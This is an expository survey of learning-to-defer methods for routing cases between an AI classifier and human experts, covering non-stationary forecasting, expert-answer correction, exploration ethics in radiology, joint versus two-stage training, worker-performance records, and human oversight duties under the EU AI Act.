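L2D-SLDS, the method in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), forecasts a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. It can use its own forecast or an expert's, and the loss is the squared error, plus a penalty if it uses the expert's. The paper compares the method with a reference that may change its choice at every step.

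The method assumes that the forecasts depend on unobserved quantities: a state shared by all experts, a private state for each expert, and a regime that determines how these states evolve. Engineers fit the model to an archive of every available expert's forecast for every past date. During use, the system receives the outcome each time but only the forecast it requested.

It can still learn about the others, because the archive shows how their forecasts move together. If experts k and ℓ are correlated and the system consults k, it changes its prediction of ℓ's forecast by

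(covariance of k and ℓ / variance of k) × (k's forecast − predicted forecast of k)

If the correlation is 0.8, seeing k's forecast removes 64% of the variance in the prediction for ℓ, even if ℓ is absent. The system then picks the option with the lowest expected cost and never tries another option just to gather information.

This also addresses the problem of unseen recovery. In one of the paper's simulations, an expert's private state keeps 65% of its value from one step to the next. A deviation of 10 units from the usual level is therefore expected to shrink to 6.5 after one step, 4.2 after two, and almost nothing after ten. The system can predict this recovery without consulting the expert, and then start consulting them again. But if the archive contains only short periods of poor performance, the system will also predict recovery from a permanent decline.

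Regret grows roughly with √T, and the bound has no separate term for each change of the best expert. Regret is measured against a reference that has the same information as the system, so the reference cannot predict random outcomes either. Much of the difficulty is in satisfying the assumptions. At least one of the fitted models must be accurate, and information about which expert is better must come from either the outcomes, which the system always sees, or the archive. If one expert changes in a way that the outcomes don't reveal, the change adds to the regret until the system consults that expert.

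L2D-SLDS had a lower average cost than all eight bandit methods in tests on temperature records from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, with four simple forecasting programs as experts. Its average cost was 9.6% lower than that of the best bandit method in Jena and between 1% and 2% lower in the other two cities. In Delhi, where each consultation carried a fee, L2D-SLDS requested only eight forecasts in 472 days. A version that chose partly at random requested forecasts on 64% of days and did worse.

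The researchers also withdrew three experts in turn and later brought them back. Over the first 20 rounds after each return, the average cost in Jena was 1.73 when the system had kept updating its estimate of the absent expert, and 1.99 when it reset the estimate to its value at the start of use.

A radiology department would have trouble building the archive because it has a radiologist's answers only for the scans she read. Engineers, by contrast, can run a forecasting program on old data at any time.

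### Correcting an expert's answer

The methods so far use an expert's answer as it stands. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let the system adjust it. A forecaster who is always two degrees too high looks poor to an ordinary deferral rule but is perfect after subtracting two. If h is the AI's own prediction and M the expert's answer, the final prediction is

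M + Δ(M − h)

The system chooses the correction Δ before it asks the expert, then applies it to the disagreement between the expert and the AI. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic curve, so it can remove a constant bias or shrink large disagreements more than small ones. The system learns one curve from the expert's own past answers and another from all experts' answers, which helps with newcomers. It gives more weight to whichever curve has better predicted that expert's errors.

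Learning the correction makes it harder to decide whom to ask. The system observes every outcome, but only the expert answers it requests. An expert's first corrected answers may be bad only because the correction is unfinished, and if the system stops asking that expert, it never finishes learning the correction. The method therefore gives a selection bonus to experts it is uncertain about, large enough to allow for the errors that an unfinished correction causes.

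The method's regret grows at most in proportion to √T · log(T + 1), compared with a reference that picks the best expert and the best allowed correction for each case before seeing the answer. The proof assumes that asking does not change the outcome or the answers, and that each expert's best correction follows one fixed formula based on the public features of the case. As in Dang's method, the formula can follow drift only if those features reveal it.

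On one artificial series and three temperature series, the method's average cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. When the researchers gave two other bandit methods the same corrections, one of them matched it on three of the four series. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from better decisions about when to ask. All the experts were computer models or simulated sensors.

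A correction for a person's bias can go out of date, just as q(x) can. If the forecaster notices her bias and stops overestimating, the old correction makes her now-perfect forecasts two degrees too low. She is more likely to notice if somebody tells her about the correction. A radiologist's yes-or-no reading also gives software less to adjust than a temperature does, although software could correct a suspicion score that tends to be too high.

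### Forgetting, restarting or tracking

Suppose two radiologists are each right on 92% of medium scans and the AI is right on 85%. One falls ill and drops to 78% overnight. The other loses one percentage point for every 50 scans she reads, so she falls behind the AI after 350.

The simplest way to follow them is to forget old answers. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses two ways to do this: a sliding window, which keeps only the latest results, and discounting, which gives each result less weight as it ages. With a window of 200 answers, the average for the ill radiologist falls below 85% after about 100 scans, and the delay causes seven extra errors. The delay is about the same for the slow decline but causes only one extra error, because she is barely worse than the AI then. A window of 50 cuts both delays to about 25 scans. However, its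 estimates have a standard error of about four points even for a healthy radiologist, so it will sometimes take scans away from her by chance.

Another approach keeps all the data until a statistical test detects a change, then starts again. *DARLING* (2026) describes this as a natural fit for rare, abrupt changes. By the formula in the previous section, a test needs about 40 scans to detect the fall from 92% to 78%. The slow decline is harder to detect because confirming a fall from 92% to 85% takes about 140 scans, and the difference is less than one point if the test compares only the latest 40 scans with the 40 before. Restarting also discards recent answers that were still nearly right.

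Tracking a hidden state uses knowledge of how people usually change. Suppose a department knows from its archive that illness lowers accuracy to 78%, and that a radiologist has a 5% chance of being ill. Each error then multiplies the odds of illness by 2.75, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.85. An ill radiologist reads about 30 scans, on average, before the estimated chance of illness reaches 50%, which is when the AI becomes the better choice. Even a perfect model is not much faster than the test, because a single right or wrong answer carries little information. Unlike the test, the model can also predict how long an illness will last. To track the slow decline, the model must include slow declines, and L2D-SLDS does not refit its model during use. The session curves that Mou and colleagues learn in advance have the same limitation.

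The temperature experiments with L2D-SLDS included all three approaches. The table gives the average cost per forecast. LinUCB is a standard bandit method that favours options whose quality is still uncertain.

| Method | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no allowance for change | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.394 |
| LinUCB with discounting | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |
| LinUCB with restarts (CUSUM test) | 0.981 | 3.030 | 2.458 |
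| LinUCB with restarts (GLR test) | 0.990 | 2.865 | 2.473 |
| Hidden state (L2D-SLDS) | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |

The versions of LinUCB that allow for change beat the plain one in only one of nine comparisons, partly because the two with restarts also had to choose at random 5% or 10% of the time. Discarding data can worsen performance when changes are mild, but it improves performance when they are large. In *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024), the best option changed abruptly several times. The ordinary method got worse with each change, while a version with a sliding window recovered.

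A system also cannot safely explore less just because conditions have been stable. The 2008 paper proves that any method with only logarithmic regret in an unchanging environment must have regret of at least the order of T/log T after T cases in some changing ones. Ignoring constants, the average regret per case is about 0.14 after 1,000 cases and 0.07 after a million. Such a method tries the apparently worse options so rarely that one of them can become the best long before the method tries it again.

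### Is it acceptable to explore on patients?

Exploration sometimes sends a patient to the party the system currently rates worse. That patient bears an extra risk for the benefit of later patients. Doctors accept a similar trade-off in randomised trials, but there they are unsure which treatment is better and the patients have agreed to take part. With a deferral system, patients are usually not asked for consent, and after thousands of cases there may be little doubt about which party is better.

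A system that never explores also puts patients at risk. In the earlier example of an unseen recovery, the records show a radiologist at 80% accuracy on medium scans, below the AI's 85%. Sending her five of the 50 scans a month causes about three extra errors a year if the 80% is still correct. If she is back at 92%, leaving all 50 with the AI leads to 42 extra errors a year. The older the 80% figure is, the less anyone knows about who is better today, and the more an exploratory case resembles a genuine trial. This argument supports occasional checks on people whose records are old, but not giving a patient a diagnosis drawn at random.

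A hospital could limit the risk to patients by exploring only when the two parties' estimates are close, or by capping the expected number of extra errors per month. But the first limit would exclude the radiologist whose measured accuracy fell furthest, so nobody would notice if she recovered. The T^(2/3) guarantee would also no longer apply, because it requires every option to have some chance of selection.

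Restricting exploration to cases where an error does little harm has a similar drawback, because it mostly yields information about the least important cases. A payment company can approve a few doubtful ten-euro purchases and treat the losses as a cost of learning. But analysts who judge small purchases well may judge large ones poorly, and a radiologist's accuracy on minor findings is weak evidence of how well she finds cancer.

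For scans, a second reading removes most of the problem. As in a random audit, a radiologist reads some of the scans that the AI would have kept, and a third person decides when the radiologist and the AI disagree. No patient then depends on the weaker party alone, and the department learns how both did on the same scan, which bandit feedback does not show. However, the extra readings take time that a department with two radiologists off sick may not have.

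Second readings do not help when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, as with declined purchases and bail. A payment company can learn the outcomes by approving some purchases it would otherwise decline, and it can budget for the losses. If a court releases someone it considers dangerous in order to improve its estimates, other people bear the risk without having agreed to it, even if the court caps the number of such releases.

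## Fitting the system to particular people or to whoever may take over

Engineers can fit the deferral rule to a particular radiologist by using her own q(x) in it. They can also fit the classifier to her, by training it to be accurate on the scans she gets wrong, even if it becomes less accurate on those she reads well. When she leaves, a department can correct the rule quickly, for instance from a context set of a few dozen of her successor's answers. Updating the classifier takes much longer, because engineers have to retrain and retest it, and a certified medical device may need a new assessment.

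In theory, the classifier never needs to be fitted to a particular expert, because the best classifier picks the most probable answer to each case whoever the expert is. But real classifiers have limited size and data, so making one better on some cases can make it worse on others.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A straight line can separate the two labels in the smaller group but not in the larger one. A classifier limited to straight lines, trained by itself on all the cases, will probably fit neither group. If engineers train it together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and defer to the expert on the larger one. If the expert then leaves, the classifier is of little use on the larger group.

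### How joint training specialises a classifier

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, compared this joint training with the usual two stages, in which engineers first make the classifier as accurate as possible and then fit a rule to it. Let d(x), between 0 and 1, be how strongly the system leans towards asking the person. During joint training, the system's prediction is a blend:

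d(x) · (person's answer) + (1 − d(x)) · (classifier's prediction)

The loss depends on this blend, plus a penalty for asking. Where d(x) is close to 1, the classifier's prediction hardly affects the loss, so training does little to improve that prediction.

They tested the idea on galaxy images labelled by volunteers and on 127 lymph-node slides that pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. With the simplest models in one of their two designs, joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus fees) by an average of 39% on galaxies and 4.5% on slides. With larger models, the average reductions were about 9% on galaxies and at most 2% on slides. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the average reduction for the largest slide model rose from almost nothing to 1.7%. With so few slides, some of these differences could be due to chance.

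More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were on a group that made up 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors on it. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. Because the human answers came from a panel, the model had adapted to weaknesses that pathologists share. Replacing one panel member with another would probably have done little harm.

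### Later comparisons of joint and two-stage training

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved limits on how much two-stage training can lose when there are two possible answers. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If d_h is the VC dimension for the classifier and d_r for the deferral rule, then for the most suitable families of that flexibility, the worst-case gap in error rate satisfies

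1 / (d_h + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d_r / d_h

With d_r = 3 and d_h = 9, the gap is between 10 and 33 percentage points. With d_h = 999, it is between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. A flexible enough classifier therefore gains little from information about who the expert is, although the deferral rule still needs it.

Two-stage training can also be more accurate than plain joint training when few cases have expert answers, as it was in experiments with CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert. Its classifier can learn from every case with a known answer, whereas plain joint training uses only those that the expert has answered too.

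Montreuil and colleagues compared joint and two-stage training on small pictures of clothing, with 8, 16 or 32 experts. When the classifier and the deferral rule shared most of their network, joint training reached about 95.9% accuracy and two-stage training about 95.5%. With separate networks, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. On its own, the jointly trained classifier was right on about 92% of the pictures, slightly more than the separately trained one.

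Joint training therefore does not have to specialise the classifier. In Montreuil's loss, every training case counts equally for the classifier, whether or not the experts got it right. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has an optional weight, α, for cases the expert got right, and a value below 1 makes the classifier concentrate on the expert's errors. Engineers normally choose α by testing different values against the same expert's answers, so they don't account for what would happen if that expert left.

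High team accuracy can hide a very poor classifier. Montreuil and colleagues also ran 45 tests of each method on CIFAR-10 images with crowdworkers' answers. With one older loss, the teams were right on about 95% of the images, but the classifier alone was never right on more than 32.3%. With Montreuil's own loss, the teams were right on about 96% and the classifier alone on at least 88.6%. A department can check for this problem by testing its classifier on all kinds of cases, including those it always defers.

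### Two classifiers and one replacement

None of these comparisons replaced the experts after training. In a hypothetical example, a department receives equal numbers of two kinds of scan, A and B, and can use either of two classifiers.

| | Scans of kind A | Scans of kind B |
|---|---|---|
| General classifier | 90% | 90% |
| Specialised classifier | 97% | 75% |
| Present expert | 80% | 96% |
| Replacement | 78% | 78% |

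While the current expert is there, the best rule gives A to the AI and B to her, whichever classifier the department uses. After she leaves, the department either updates the rule or keeps the old one.

| | Team with general classifier | Team with specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Present expert | 93% | 96.5% |
| Replacement, updated rule | 90% | 87.5% |
| Replacement, old rule | 84% | 87.5% |

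The general classifier is the better choice for the replacement only if someone updates the rule. Under the old rule, a person reads every B scan, so the general classifier's 90% on B goes unused. The classifiers then differ only on A, where the specialised one is seven points better. An updated rule sends the B scans to the AI if the classifier is general, but leaves them with the replacement if it is specialised, because the replacement's 78% on B is better than the specialised classifier's 75%.

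Both teams lose nine points under the old rule, according to the cost formula given earlier. Six of those points are avoidable with the general classifier, but none are avoidable with the specialised one.

Let p be the share of cases that arrive while the replacement is on duty. The specialised classifier is always seven points better on A. On B, the choice of classifier makes no difference while the present expert is there, but with the replacement and an updated rule, the general one gives 90% instead of 78%. Since the two kinds of scan are equally common, specialising pays if

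7 > 12 · p

that is, unless the replacement handles more than about 58% of the cases. If p is the chance of a permanent replacement before the system goes into use, the threshold is the same.

Updating the deferral rule slowly strengthens the case for a specialised classifier. If a locum covers a whole month and the department takes more than about 12 days to update the rule, the specialised classifier does better even during that month. A department that rarely checks its deferral rule therefore gets little protection from a general classifier.

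### The case for tailoring the classifier

The case for a specialised classifier depends on no available classifier being good at everything. This is often true for rare diseases, which have few training scans. But the experiments and the theorem above suggest that specialising helps less as classifiers become more flexible. If a new general classifier reached 97% accuracy on both kinds of scan, there would be no need to give up accuracy on one kind to improve it on the other.

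It also assumes that people's strengths last. A tailored classifier takes months to become worthwhile, and in that time fatigue, lost practice or a changed case mix can alter q(x). The assumption is more plausible for strengths that a whole profession shares. If the replacement were right on 94% of B scans instead of 78%, the specialised team would reach 95.5% and the general one 92%, so specialising would still gain 3.5 points. The diversity of possible experts therefore matters for the classifier as well as the rule.

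Finally, it assumes that it is useful for the AI's errors to differ from the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) offers some support from a related problem, in which a person receives an AI's forecasts without knowing exactly how accurate they are, only that their correlation with the truth is at least some minimum. If the AI's errors are also uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use the forecasts in a way that is certain to help. If the errors are positively correlated, such a guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person.

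People's and language models' errors were positively correlated in data from real forecasting and social-science tasks. Telling the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Training a classifier on what people get wrong is a more direct way to make its errors differ from theirs.

Byun and Wilder's result covers uncertainty about the AI but treats the person as known, and a replacement changes the person. The specialised classifier in the example makes most of its errors on B, where the current expert is strong and her replacement isn't.

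### The case for a general classifier

The opposite argument assumes that staff will change during the classifier's lifetime. In most departments they will, but the strength of the argument depends on how many cases the newcomers handle and how different they are. A hospital that uses locums for one week in ten is far below the 58% in the example, while a platform that replaces most of its moderators every year may be above it.

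The next premise is that someone will notice the change and update the rule. A new name on the rota is easy to notice, but a small clinic might need half a year of random audits to detect a gradual loss of skill. During that time, the general classifier loses its seven points on A and gains nothing on B.

A general classifier also gives the team a higher minimum accuracy. If the rule is always up to date, the team's accuracy cannot fall below the classifier's own average, which is 90% for the general classifier and 86% for the specialised one. The difference matters most to a department that might one day have nobody competent on duty. However, this minimum depends on the estimate of c(x), and it no longer holds if the AI gets worse on a new kind of scan without anyone noticing.

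### Designing for the average person or the worst one

A department can choose one rule for everybody instead of adapting it to each person. The rule can defer when the average person who might be on duty is at least as good as the AI, or only when the worst plausible person is. The table compares these options when the replacement handles 30% of the cases.

| Design | Present expert | Replacement | All cases |
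|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier, rule for the average person | 93% | 84% | 90.3% |
| General classifier, rule for the worst person | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| General classifier, adaptable rule | 93% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Specialised classifier, adaptable rule | 96.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |

The average person is right on 90.6% of the B scans, barely more than the general classifier, so the average rule defers them all. The average rule gains little over the worst-case rule and does much worse whenever the replacement is on duty. The adaptable rule matches whichever of the two does better for each person.

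An adaptable rule can be added to an existing classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) treats the classifier as fixed and derives the best deferral rule for it. But without information about the person on duty, the department has to plan for the average or the worst case.

To prepare a software agent to play games with unfamiliar partners, engineers commonly train it with an even mix of partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead design for the worst case, continually adjusting the mix towards the partners that are worst for the agent as it learns. Their agents were more robust than those trained with the usual methods, including in a cooking game. They prove that the ideal solution does at least as well with any other mix of the same training partners as it does with the worst mix. This guarantee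 does not automatically cover partners missing from the training set.

They distinguish two meanings of "worst". One is the lowest score with any partner, which suits tasks such as surgery where results must not fall below some level. The other is the largest regret, meaning the gap between the agent's score and the best score possible with that partner. In the radiology example, with an adaptable rule and only these two classifiers to choose from, the two criteria disagree:

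- **Lowest accuracy:** the general classifier's lowest result is 90% and the specialised one's is 87.5%, so the department should choose the general one.
- **Largest regret:** the general classifier falls 3.5 points short of the best choice for the present expert, and the specialised one falls 2.5 points short of the best choice for the replacement, so the department should choose the specialised one.

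Adding one more person to the list can reverse the second answer. With a trainee who is right on 70% of both kinds of scan, the general team would reach 90% and the specialised one 86%. The specialised classifier's largest regret would then be four points, and both criteria would favour the general classifier. This happens even if the trainee almost never works alone, because neither criterion includes how likely each person is to be on duty. Leaving that out is reasonable when nobody knows who will be on duty, but a department with a staff rota usually knows enough to use an average.

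### Records of individual performance

An adaptable rule requires records of how often each person is right, perhaps by type of case and by hour. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could reuse these records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for the deferral decision. Managers could also misread them, because whoever receives the hardest cases tends to look less accurate than equally skilled colleagues.

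Monitoring could also make the records less useful. A radiologist who expects her accuracy to affect her pay has a reason to avoid difficult scans, ask colleagues for help with audited ones, or hide that she is tired. The estimates would then describe how she works when her job is at stake.

A department can limit the risk by keeping less data about its staff. It could estimate accuracy for a whole grade of staff, store only recent answers, or delete individual results once it has updated the estimate. But replacing the adaptable rule with the average one lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 90.3% in the table above, and short records make it harder to tell a slow decline from chance variation. Still, the deferral rule needs only an estimate of q(x), so there is no technical reason to show managers a ranking of their staff.

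### When distrust of a tired person reduces oversight

A system that detects a radiologist getting tired gives her fewer scans. If its estimates are right, patients benefit. But Mou and colleagues point out that this reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the AI is making the mistakes. They recommend that experts remain able to override the system.

Suppose the system estimates that the AI is right on 85% of medium scans and the tired radiologist on 80%, so it gives them all to the AI. But a new scanner has lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, so the department gets five fewer correct answers per 100 of these scans than if the radiologist had read them. It also loses the readings that might have revealed the problem, because her disagreements with the AI would have appeared long before any missed cancers.

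Letting her take scans back helps only if she can see which scans the AI has kept and has time to look at them. She may also be too tired to choose well. A rested second radiologist, or a review of a random sample of the AI's decisions the next morning, would keep some oversight without relying on her when she is tired.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these safeguards for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act calls developers "providers" and organisations that use a system "deployers", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

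- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

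These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, which would ordinarily include radiology software sold as a medical device.

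A tailored deferral rule might have to comply earlier than the classifier it works with. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A rule that sends scans to radiologists according to their measured accuracy could fit that description, but a rule based only on the average radiologist probably would not.

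A deferral system can comply with Article 14 while the AI decides most cases alone, because the article does not require a person to check every decision. But a hospital cannot assume that the radiologist who reads the deferred scans is also overseeing the AI. She never sees the scans the AI handles alone, so she cannot notice or reverse its errors on them. Someone else needs access to those decisions, or she needs time set aside to review them. A locum who takes over the oversight needs the training and authority that Article 26 requires, even if she reads scans accurately.
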